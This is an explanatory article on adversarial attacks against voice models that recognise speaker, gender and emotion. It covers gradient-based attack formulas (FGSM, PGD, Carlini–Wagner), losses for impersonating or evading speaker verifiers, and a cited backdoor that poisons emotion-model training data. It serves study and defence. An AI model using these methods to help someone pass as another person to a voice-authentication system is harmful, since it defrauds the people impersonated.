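# Adversarial attacks on speaker, gender and emotion recognition from voice

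## How machines recognise a voice, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial attack on voice recognition is a small, deliberate change to a recording that makes a model misidentify the speaker, or the speaker's gender or emotion, without changing how people perceive any of these. For example, an attacker might add a faint, carefully shaped hiss to a six-second clip of a woman talking angrily. Listeners would still hear the same angry woman, but three models that had correctly recognised her identity, gender and emotion would now label the speaker as someone else, male and sad.

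The clip is a composite, but each part is based on an experiment. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, Gong and Poellabauer (2017) trained neural networks to tell men from women, angry speech from sad, and four speakers from one another. They used IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten speakers, and altered test recordings separately for each task. On one of their two network designs, the error rate rose from 12% to 31% for gender, from 16% to 48% for emotion and from 31% to 62% for speaker. Blind guessing would be wrong 50% of the time with two labels and 75% of the time with four. Ten listeners heard five of the altered clips and named the emotion correctly every time and the gender 98% of the time. They were not asked to identify the speaker, because they would have had to know the voices already. "The same woman" is therefore the least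 well supported part of the example. Gong and Poellabauer also did not try to fool all three models with a single clip.

### From sound to a label

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a computer measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. According to a textbook chapter from Stanford University, microphone speech often has 16,000 samples a second and telephone speech 8,000. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so a recording at 16,000 samples a second holds only frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A sample is typically a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, which software then rescales, often to between −1 and 1. Gong and Poellabauer scaled their samples to between 0 and 1 and cut or padded every clip to six seconds. At 16,000 samples a second, the angry woman's six-second clip is a list of 96,000 numbers,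 and an attacker can slightly change every one of them.

This list, the waveform, shows when a voice is loud, but it is hard to tell from it at a glance whose voice it is. The mix of frequencies is more informative. In voiced sounds, the vocal folds open and close at a regular rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. In an example from Stanford University, the waveform of a vowel from a telephone call repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, or about 258 times a second. A spectrogram shows how the whole mix of frequencies changes over time. To make one, the computer cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, one starting every 10 milliseconds or so, and uses Fourier analysis to break each frame into its component frequencies. The method in the online *Speech Recognition Course* keeps the strength of each component and discards its phase (where in its cycle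 the component starts).

Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and many speech models copy this with the mel scale. A frequency of f hertz becomes m mels:

m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

The first 1,000 Hz span 1,000 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 694. In the next step, described in a Columbia University lecture, a bank of triangular filters spaced evenly in mels adds up the energy around each filter's centre, and the logarithm of each sum becomes one value in the output. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024) fed this log-mel spectrogram to their emotion models in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*. Other networks take the raw samples directly. Either way, the answer is calculated from the samples, so a change to the samples can change the answer.

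Rebuilding a waveform from its features is harder than extracting them, because the features contain less information than the waveform. Gong and Poellabauer rebuilt some clips from a compact set of mel-based features, without adding an attack, and their listeners judged only 6% of these natural. This is why the two researchers altered the waveform directly.

Clips differ in length, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size. Aalto University's *Paralinguistic speech processing*, a textbook chapter on extracting information other than the words from speech, describes the older method, which measures many features in every frame and keeps only statistics over the whole clip, such as the mean, the variance and the extremes. Baseline systems for the field's annual competition traditionally used more than 6,000 such values. A neural network instead learns to produce its own fixed-size summary.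 For gender or emotion, the last layer turns the summary into one score per label, and the system chooses the label with the highest score. A speaker-recognition network usually outputs the summary itself, a list of numbers called a speaker embedding.

### Whose voice it is

Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, divide the working life of a speaker-recognition system into training, enrolment and recognition. Training adjusts the network on a large number of voices until recordings of one person give similar embeddings and recordings of different people do not. At enrolment a customer speaks a few samples and the system stores the resulting embedding. Later a new recording comes in, and the system compares its embedding with the stored one, most often by cosine similarity:

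s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens.

In speaker verification the person claims to be somebody in particular, and the system accepts the claim if the similarity reaches a score threshold, θ. In speaker identification nobody claims anything, and the system compares the recording with everyone enrolled. A closed-set system always returns the best match, even for a complete stranger. An open-set system may also answer "none of them". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, write the open-set rule for a recording x like this:

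D(x) = the speaker i with the highest score Sᵢ(x), if that score is at least θ; otherwise reject

Verification uses the same rule with one person enrolled, and closed-set identification uses it without the threshold. The threshold makes attacks harder. An attacker facing a closed-set system only has to outscore the other enrolled speakers, but with an open-set system or a verifier the score must also exceed θ, which the attacker may not know.

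Wherever the operator sets θ, some impostors usually get through and some genuine speakers do not. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

false acceptance rate = accepted impostor trials / all impostor trials

false rejection rate = rejected genuine trials / all genuine trials

Raising θ lowers the first rate and raises the second. The value at which they are equal, called the equal error rate, is the usual single-number summary of a verifier's performance. It has become very low. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 63,934 speakers and reached 0.35% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test of 37,611 pairs of recordings, using four seconds of audio from each recording. The rate was 1.06% on a list with harder impostors and 1.99% on a stress test with 26 kinds of degraded audio.

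At 0.35%, roughly one impostor trial in 285 succeeds. The impostors in such a test are other people talking normally, not trying to get in, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when somebody does try. Gong and Poellabauer saw this in a small experiment, where the gender and emotion models made similar numbers of mistakes on clean audio, but the emotion models degraded much faster under attack.

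### Gender and emotion

A gender or emotion classifier is simpler than a verifier. It chooses from a few labels fixed at training, and speakers don't enrol. It usually has no threshold, so it gives every clip one of those labels, even a cough or a door slam. Aalto University distinguishes speaker traits, such as gender and age, which change slowly if at all, from states such as emotion, which may last no longer than a sentence. Emotion models therefore commonly work on a single utterance.

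The two tasks differ more in what counts as the right answer. The gender label in a dataset like IEMOCAP is a fact about the speaker, which the dataset's makers recorded as either male or female. What a speaker feels cannot be measured directly, as Aalto University points out, so researchers rely on actors, annotators, or both. Facchinetti and colleagues used three acted collections. For the German one, EmoDB, ten actors spoke ten sentences in seven emotional styles, and 20 listeners assessed each sentence. For the Italian one, EMOVO, six actors spoke 14 sentences, and two groups of 24 listeners recognised the intended emotion 80% of the time.

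The "true" emotion in EMOVO is the one an actor set out to portray, and one in five judgements of the unaltered recordings did not match it. An emotion model's "error" is a mismatch with a label of this kind. Attacks on these models still matter, because a model that labels a clip "angry" and the same clip with a faint hiss "sad" has a problem whatever the speaker felt. Comparing the model's two answers is more reliable than comparing its answer with the label, because it doesn't depend on the label being right. Some models rate emotion on a scale instead of choosing a category. An attack can then only shift the rating, and the researcher has to decide how large a shift counts as a successful attack.

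### Adversarial examples, defined

Let x be the original waveform, f the model and y the correct label. The perturbation δ is a second list of numbers, as long as x, and the attacker adds the two together. In the definition that Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, use, x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ < ε

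where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the perturbation and ε is its upper limit. Gong and Poellabauer require f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) instead, meaning that the answer must change. The two conditions come apart whenever the model was wrong to begin with. Gong and Poellabauer's speaker models erred on 27% and 31% of clean clips, and under the first definition every one of those clips already counts as a success for a perturbation of zero.

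Neither formula has a listener in it. The size limit stands in for the requirement that people perceive the recording as before, which Chen and colleagues put in words: ordinary users must still recognise the original speaker. How well the stand-in works is an empirical matter, and it depends first of all on how one measures size. Two norms are common:

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one sample

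L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the overall size of the change

In audio work, ε usually limits how much any single sample can change, and the size of that change depends on how the researchers scaled the recording. An ε of 0.02 allows a change of about 1,311 steps per sample if the full 16-bit scale is mapped to the range from 0 to 1, but only about 655 if it is mapped to the range from −1 to 1.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the perturbation with the speech it sits in. As a ratio of powers, in decibels, it is

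SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²)

for a waveform centred on zero. A perturbation with a tenth of the speech's average (root-mean-square) amplitude has a hundredth of its power, which gives 20 dB; a hundredth of the amplitude gives 40 dB. Higher is quieter. The same ε therefore gives a better ratio on a shout than on a whisper. (Some papers compute the ratio by other formulas, and their decibels are not comparable with these.)

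Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit recordings and see the output, which may be a numerical score for each possible answer or only the final decision. Having only the decision makes the attack harder. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the design of a network but not its parameters. An attacker with no access at all can still build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real model.

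A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, such as a particular customer of a bank, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. With only two labels, as in a two-way gender model, there is only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears. A verifier also has only two outputs, accept and reject, but its two errors serve different purposes. Getting a stranger accepted is impersonation, while getting one's own voice rejected is evasion, which a person might want for privacy. In open-set identification, definitions of "untargeted" differ. Chen and colleagues mean that the system mistakes the speaker for any one of the enrolled people, while Lan and colleagues also include cases where the system fails to identify the speaker at all. An attack success rate is the share of altered recordings that produce the intended error, so readers need to know which error the researchers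 intended in order to interpret it.

### Who does the perceiving

An attack that changes the "perceived" speaker, gender or emotion changes the machine's output and is supposed to leave human perception unchanged. This is possible because models and listeners can rely on different parts of the signal, as can two models with different tasks. *DUAP* (2026) builds on the difference between models. A transcription model depends mostly on the sounds that make up words and largely suppresses the speaker's individual characteristics, while a speaker-recognition model does roughly the reverse. *DUAP* found that the waveform changes that disrupt one kind of model were nearly perpendicular to those that disrupt the other, so a single perturbation could work against both.

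The similarity between two voice embeddings is not a reliable measure of how alike the voices sound. Developers of synthetic speech routinely use cosine similarity as a cheap substitute for human judges, and they choose the embedding model by how well it performs at verification. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that the link between verification performance and fine human judgements of similarity is largely unexplored. A high score between an altered clip and a victim's enrolled voice shows that the model places them close together, but it doesn't establish that the clip sounds like the victim.

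### Spoofing and backdoors

Other ways of deceiving a voice system change what people hear. A replay attack plays back a genuine recording of the victim. Voice cloning synthesises new speech in the victim's voice, voice conversion turns one person's speech into another's, and in mimicry a person imitates the victim. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack on voice authentication, a replay, to the 1990s. They also describe how criminals used a cloned voice of a company director, backed up by emails, to get about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. The cloned voice had to convince a person on the telephone, so a perturbation that affects only a model would not have worked.

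The categories can overlap. Anti-spoofing detectors try to tell live speech from replayed or artificial speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) recounts how the public collections for testing them started with early synthetic voices in 2015 and moved on to replays and neural deepfakes. The latest collections include adversarial attacks. In *ASVspoof 5* (2024), some clips are synthetic or converted speech with an adversarial filter added. People hear an artificial copy of the target's voice, and the filter is meant to get it past the machines.

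ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device, which here is the microphone. By that wording, the standard covers an adversarial clip played through a loudspeaker but not the same clip uploaded as a file.

Backdoors are easier to confuse with adversarial examples, because both attacks can use a recording with a small added signal. But a backdoor depends on tampering with the model's training, while an adversarial example works on a model that nobody has tampered with. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) added a quiet snippet of synthetic speech to part of an emotion model's training data and relabelled those clips "angry". The trained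 model behaved almost normally on clean speech but classified speech as "angry" when the snippet was present. The same snippet should have almost no effect on a model trained on clean data.

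## How a small change to the waveform changes the label

An attacker who can change only the recording can adjust any of the 96,000 samples in a six-second clip, but random changes rarely alter the label. Most attacks therefore use a calculation from model training to choose the changes.

A network's loss, J(x, y), measures how badly the network does on recording x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, so a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30. In training, the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each sample. The result is the gradient with respect to the input,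 which has one number per sample:

g = ∇ₓ J(x, y)

To raise the loss, sample i must go up if gᵢ is positive and down if it is negative. One run of backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes all 96,000 values. Backpropagation requires the model's parameters, but an attacker who can see only the model's scores can estimate the gradient from many queries.

### One step along the gradient

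For a small enough perturbation, a straight-line estimate of the new loss is close to the truth:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker's task is to make the added terms as large as possible without moving any sample by more than ε. Each term involves a different sample, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every sample gives the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

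δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This perturbation moves every sample by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The estimated rise is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Because the attacker limits each sample separately, δ does not depend on the sizes of the gᵢ, and a sample with hardly any influence moves as far as the most influential one. If the attacker limits the L2 norm instead, the best perturbation is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes the most influential samples the most.

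For a targeted attack on a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

Neither version is sure to work. A higher loss means the correct label has become less probable, but the model's answer changes only when another label becomes more probable than the correct one.

### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that moving each sample by a tiny amount should do much at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a single neuron that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The perturbation changes this total by

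w · δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ

If every δᵢ is ε in size and has the same sign as its weight, all the terms are positive and the change is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The number of terms, n, grows with the length of the recording, while the limit ε stays the same. Gong and Poellabauer, who applied the argument to speech, call this the accumulation effect.

With n = 96,000 samples, an average weight of 0.001 and ε = 0.02, each sample contributes only 0.00002, but together they shift the neuron by 0.02 × 0.001 × 96,000 = 1.92. If the same changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift would be 0.00002 × √96,000, or about 0.006. The aligned perturbation is no louder than the random one but has about 310 times the effect. Random noise would need 310 times the amplitude to match it, which is about 50 dB more and far outside the range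 of the recording. A network can therefore label a recording correctly despite random noise and still mislabel it when someone adds noise of the same strength designed for that network.

The example needs two corrections. The first comes from *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018). Designers normally set a neuron's initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, where n is its number of inputs, to keep its output in a steady range. The aligned shift then grows with √n instead of n, so doubling the length of a clip would raise it by about 41%, not 100%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained networks of many common designs. They found that the pattern persisted after training on images, though strong regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the network's responses smooth) weakened it.

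A second correction is needed because Gong and Poellabauer's argument assumes a neuron that takes in the entire waveform, but the first layer of their networks has filters only 40 samples wide. Matching the signs of the perturbation to those of the weights changes the output of a 40-input neuron about 6 times as much as random signs would, not 310 times. The small changes therefore have to add up across the whole network. The straight-line estimate of the loss accounts for this because it sums over all 96,000 samples, with the gradient in place of the weights. The argument therefore holds as long as the straight line closely approximates the network's behavior.

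### Where the linear account stops

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their best evidence is that a linear classifier with no hidden layers has the same weakness. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but got 99% wrong after a one-step attack. Linearity is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, though it may not explain those of deep networks.

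Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear account on image classifiers made of exactly linear pieces. The straight line from an image to its altered copy crossed many pieces, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. The gradient at the original image was therefore a poor guide to the gradients further along. By contrast, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the target label's score rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold, because a gradient with thousands of entries can change a lot while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. The experiments also used different attacks. Still, the linear account is clearly incomplete.

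A more recent possible explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations, and it represents more features than that space has dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps this interference small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features by tiny amounts, chosen so that the interference adds up on one target, and the errors grow from layer to layer. Small effects accumulate here too, but across features instead of samples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that training toy networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition, and found indirect signs of the same in an image classifier. They also note that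 researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks separately and varied how similarly they arranged features internally. As the arrangements became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between the networks rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. All of this evidence comes from images and artificial data, so applying it to voices is an extrapolation.

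### More steps

If the gradient changes along the way, the natural remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every sample within ε of its original value and within the range the file format allows, so the total change stays within the bound however many steps the attacker takes.

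Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 photographs. A single step halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Raising ε as far as 32 made little further difference, and above 32 the perturbation began to destroy the picture. Repeated small steps produced finer perturbations that fooled the classifier more often and left the picture recognisable.

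Projected gradient descent is the general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

where Π moves the result to the nearest permitted recording. For a limit on each sample, that is the same as clipping. With an L2 limit, Π scales the perturbation down whenever its overall size exceeds ε, and the step follows g/‖g‖₂ instead of the signs. Mądry and colleagues also began each run from a random point within the bound, in case the original input was a bad place to start. In practice that is the main difference between the two methods: *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a widely used software library, treats the basic iterative method as projected gradient descent without the random start.

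Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a perturbation from the one-step method can never do.

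The same formulas are still in use against voices. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested their defence with projected gradient descent and with a variant that has momentum. The variant keeps a running direction v, which starts at zero, and takes its signs from that:

vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + ∇ₓ J(xₖ) / ‖∇ₓ J(xₖ)‖₁

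xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(vₖ₊₁))

The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values, and μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over, which keeps the updates steadier when the gradient changes sharply between steps. A verifier has no list of labels, so J is now an objective based on the similarity score. The attacker raises this score for impersonation and lowers it for evasion.

### Looking for the smallest change

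The methods so far fix a limit and do as much damage as they can within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

A computer can't solve this by following gradients, because the label stays the same until it suddenly switches. The attack therefore replaces the condition with a quantity that changes gradually. Let Zᵢ be the network's raw score for label i, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and define

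h(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The inner part is the lead of the strongest rival over the target. It is positive while a rival is ahead and negative once the target wins. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target has to be: at κ = 0 the attack is satisfied as soon as the target draws level, and a larger κ gives a more confident error at the price of a larger perturbation. The attacker then minimises

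‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change quiet. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the recording unchanged. If it is too large, the search moves quickly to the target label without keeping the change small. The attack finds a suitable c with a 20-step binary search. For an untargeted attack, one can replace the inner part of h with the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

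The altered samples must also stay within the valid range. For a recording scaled to between 0 and 1, the attacker writes each one as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1) and searches over u. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any u gives a valid recording.

That paper compared the attacks for an average target label, with no limit on ε. The one-step method produced the chosen label on 42% of handwritten digits and 2% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The iterated method succeeded on 100% and 99%, and the new attack on 100% of both. A model that withstands the one-step method may therefore still fail against a stronger attack. The new attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but it never took more than a few minutes per image.

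### Waveform or features

In audio there is a further choice, because many models first convert the waveform into features such as a mel spectrogram. An attacker could perturb the features and rebuild the sound from them. Gong and Poellabauer split the resulting change to the waveform into two parts:

total change = conversion loss + adversarial perturbation

The conversion loss can be the larger part of the distortion, because a compact set of mel-based features describes a frame of 160 to 320 samples with only 13 to 39 numbers. Gong and Poellabauer measured this loss and found it equivalent to their own perturbation at ε = 0.101. Their waveform attack had already reduced every classifier to chance-level accuracy at ε = 0.08, so a feature-level attack of this kind starts with more distortion than the waveform attack needs in total.

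A slight edit to a feature can also require a large change to the waveform's samples, because features are computed from the waveform using squares and logarithms. The frames of a spectrogram overlap, so neighbouring values depend on each other, and after an arbitrary edit there may be no waveform that produces all of them.

Gong and Poellabauer avoided the problem by choosing networks that take raw samples. An attack can also backpropagate through mel features to the samples, because the steps that compute those features from the waveform are differentiable. Bai and colleagues define their attacks on the waveform, even though speaker verifiers typically take such features as input.

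### When the gradient fades

The model that Gong and Poellabauer wanted to attack, WaveRNN, posed another difficulty. It cuts the clip into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds, runs each frame through convolutional layers (banks of short filters that slide along the signal), and passes the results in order to a recurrent layer. A recurrent layer keeps a state s and updates it at every frame, in the simplest case by

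sⱼ = tanh(Uxⱼ + Wsⱼ₋₁)

where xⱼ is now the input from frame j, and U and W are matrices of weights. The label depends on the last state, so frame i can influence it only through all the states in between:

∂J/∂xᵢ = ∂J/∂sₙ · ∂sₙ/∂sₙ₋₁ · … · ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂sᵢ · ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ

If the gradient shrinks by a tenth at each step back from one state to the previous one, only 0.9¹⁴⁹ of it, or about 0.00000015, reaches the first of 150 frames. In Gong and Poellabauer's trained model, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 of the 96,000 samples, even though the model used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design meant to retain information for longer. The attack therefore made meaningful changes only to the end of the clip.

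They regarded this as an inherent problem of recurrent networks, but their proof is incomplete because it bounds each factor by the slope of tanh, which is at most 1, and leaves out W, which can enlarge the factor again. The sign function also discards size, so a gradient of 0.00000015 moves a sample by the full ε, just as a gradient of 1 would. Problems arise when values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero or rounding errors determine their sign. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* documents that kind of rounding in image classifiers. In later work on emotion recognition, Facchinetti and colleagues successfully attacked networks with LSTM layers using gradients computed directly on those networks.

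Gong and Poellabauer's solution was to build the perturbations on a substitute network, WaveCNN. Its first layers have the same design as WaveRNN's, but it joins the outputs of all the frames and passes them to more convolutional layers instead of a recurrent one. Its gradient reaches every sample. They then tried the perturbations on both networks.

### The first test on speaker, gender and emotion

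Gong and Poellabauer posted the study in 2017 and published it at a workshop in December 2018. They wrote that all earlier attacks on speech systems had targeted transcription. Their gender task used all of IEMOCAP, with 5,239 utterances by men and 4,800 by women. The emotion task used 1,103 angry and 1,084 sad utterances, and the speaker task used 3,630 utterances by two men and two women. For each task, they trained both networks on 75% of the clips, tuned them on 5% and tested them on 20%. They limited emotion to two labels and identity to four speakers because attacking a model that already fails on clean speech shows little.

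The attack was the fast gradient sign method, applied twice. Error rates rose as follows:

| Task | ε | WaveRNN (attacked through the substitute) | WaveCNN (attacked directly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two labels | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion, angry or sad | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Speaker, one of four | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

The rows use different values of ε, so they can't be used to rank the tasks. At ε = 0.02, the value used for the clips in the listening test, the emotion models were wrong 51% and 46.5% of the time, and the gender models were wrong 31% and 25% of the time.

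These results established that the attack works on voices as well as pictures and that it can transfer between two network designs. They are weaker evidence about how vulnerable deployed systems are, because ten people offer little variety in male and female voices, and a speaker model that confuses four people on almost a third of clean clips is much less accurate than a modern verifier.

An attack can push a model's error rate above that of blind guessing, as the 99% error on 3s and 7s shows, though Gong and Poellabauer treat the rates for guessing, 50% and 75%, as the highest possible. An attack that fully controlled a two-label model would make it wrong nearly every time. Gong and Poellabauer's models ended up near chance, which also happens when a disturbance merely masks the cue that a model relies on.

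An adversarial example usually works best on the model it came from, yet in the table, examples made from WaveCNN affected WaveRNN more in all three tasks. The order was different at very small ε, where WaveCNN's errors rose steadily while WaveRNN's barely changed at first and then rose sharply. Gong and Poellabauer explain the transfer by the shared design of the models' first layers, which probably learned similar filters, but this doesn't explain why WaveRNN was affected more than WaveCNN.

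The direct attack may have been weak. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a paper on protecting image classifiers, treats a transferred attack that beats a direct attack on the same model as a sign that the direct attack was poor or the gradients were misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that transferred attacks are especially good at bypassing unusable gradients, which fits WaveRNN. But Gong and Poellabauer reported no direct attack on WaveRNN for comparison, and two steps are few by later standards.

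The other possibility is that WaveRNN was more sensitive to noise of any kind. A fast-gradient-sign perturbation is loud for its ε because it moves every sample by the full amount. If the speech in a clip has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, a single step with ε = 0.02 leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of only 14 dB. Gong and Poellabauer played listeners clips with equally strong white noise, but did not report classifier error rates for these clips. Without those rates, it is unclear how much of the rise from 31% to 62% came from the shape of the perturbation and how much from its loudness.

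Other experiments suggest that the perturbation's shape matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network with random noise added to its inputs, using the same ε as their attack. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. In speaker recognition, *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found that adding white noise to the training data did not protect a model against adversarial perturbations.

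## Changing the recognised speaker when the model is known

Against a speaker verifier, the attacker has no label to change and works on the similarity score instead.

Let E(x) be the embedding that the network computes from recording x, let a be the attacker's own enrolled embedding, and let v be the victim's. The attacker minimises one of two losses over δ, keeping every sample within ε:

to evade recognition: L = s(E(x + δ), a)

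to pass as the victim: L = 1 − s(E(x + δ), v)

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the enrolled embedding stays fixed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, combined both goals in one formula for the one-step attack. For a cosine score and an enrolled embedding e, it reads

δ = k · ε · sign(∇ₓ s(E(x), e))

with k = −1 to lower the score and k = 1 to raise it.

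A high score for the victim may not be enough if the recording still resembles the attacker even more. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, add a term that also pushes the recording away from its real speaker, whose embedding is a:

max(0, s(E(x + δ), a) − s(E(x + δ), v) + m)

The term is zero once the victim's score leads by at least m.

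### Why a chosen identity is harder

Suppose a verifier's threshold is 0.50, and a new recording of Alice scores 0.70 against her own enrolled voice and 0.05 against Bob's (all invented scores). Alice has to lower the 0.70 to just under 0.50 to avoid recognition, or raise the 0.05 to 0.50 to be accepted as Bob. If each small step along the gradient moves either score by 0.03, evasion takes 7 steps and impersonation takes 15.

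The direction in which an embedding moves matters even more than how far it moves. An attack can stop the system recognising Alice by moving her embedding away from her enrolled voice in almost any direction, but to make the system accept her as Bob, it must move the embedding towards his. Two of the verifiers that Bai and colleagues attacked use embeddings of 512 numbers. In a space that large, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04, positive or negative, with any given voice, so an embedding pointing that way would almost always be rejected, whether it was compared with Alice's voice or Bob's. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but it is still easier to get Alice rejected than to get her accepted as Bob. Li and colleagues point out that even random noise can make a system reject its owner, so they judged their attacks mainly by false acceptances.

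Bhattacharya and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used embedding network. Ten steps of projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time without a target speaker but only 12.4% of the time with one. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 99.95% and 82.6% of the time, respectively, and took about 66 seconds per recording. The 12.4% figure probably makes impersonation look harder than it is, because each step was as large as ε, the limit on the total perturbation, and so too coarse for careful adjustment. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used the same nominal ε of 0.01 with 20 steps, each a twentieth of that size, and impersonated chosen speakers successfully every time on the researchers' own copy of ECAPA-TDNN.

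### From the first verifier to 0% accuracy

The first attack on an end-to-end neural verifier came from Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*. Their network computed an embedding from each recording, averaged those from enrolment, and converted the cosine similarity into a probability that the speakers matched. They trained versions on two speech collections and two kinds of acoustic features. After a one-step attack, false acceptances rose as follows:

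| Collection | Mel spectrum | Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| YOHO | 1.5% → 69.8% | 4.9% → 94.6% |
| NTIMIT | 11.0% → 79.2% | 1.7% → 82.1% |

Cepstral coefficients are a compact summary of the mel spectrum. These verifiers were weak, with only 82% to 88% accuracy on clean speech. Kreuk and colleagues added the perturbation to the features and fed them directly to the network, so the table doesn't account for any effectiveness the attack would lose when the features are turned back into sound.

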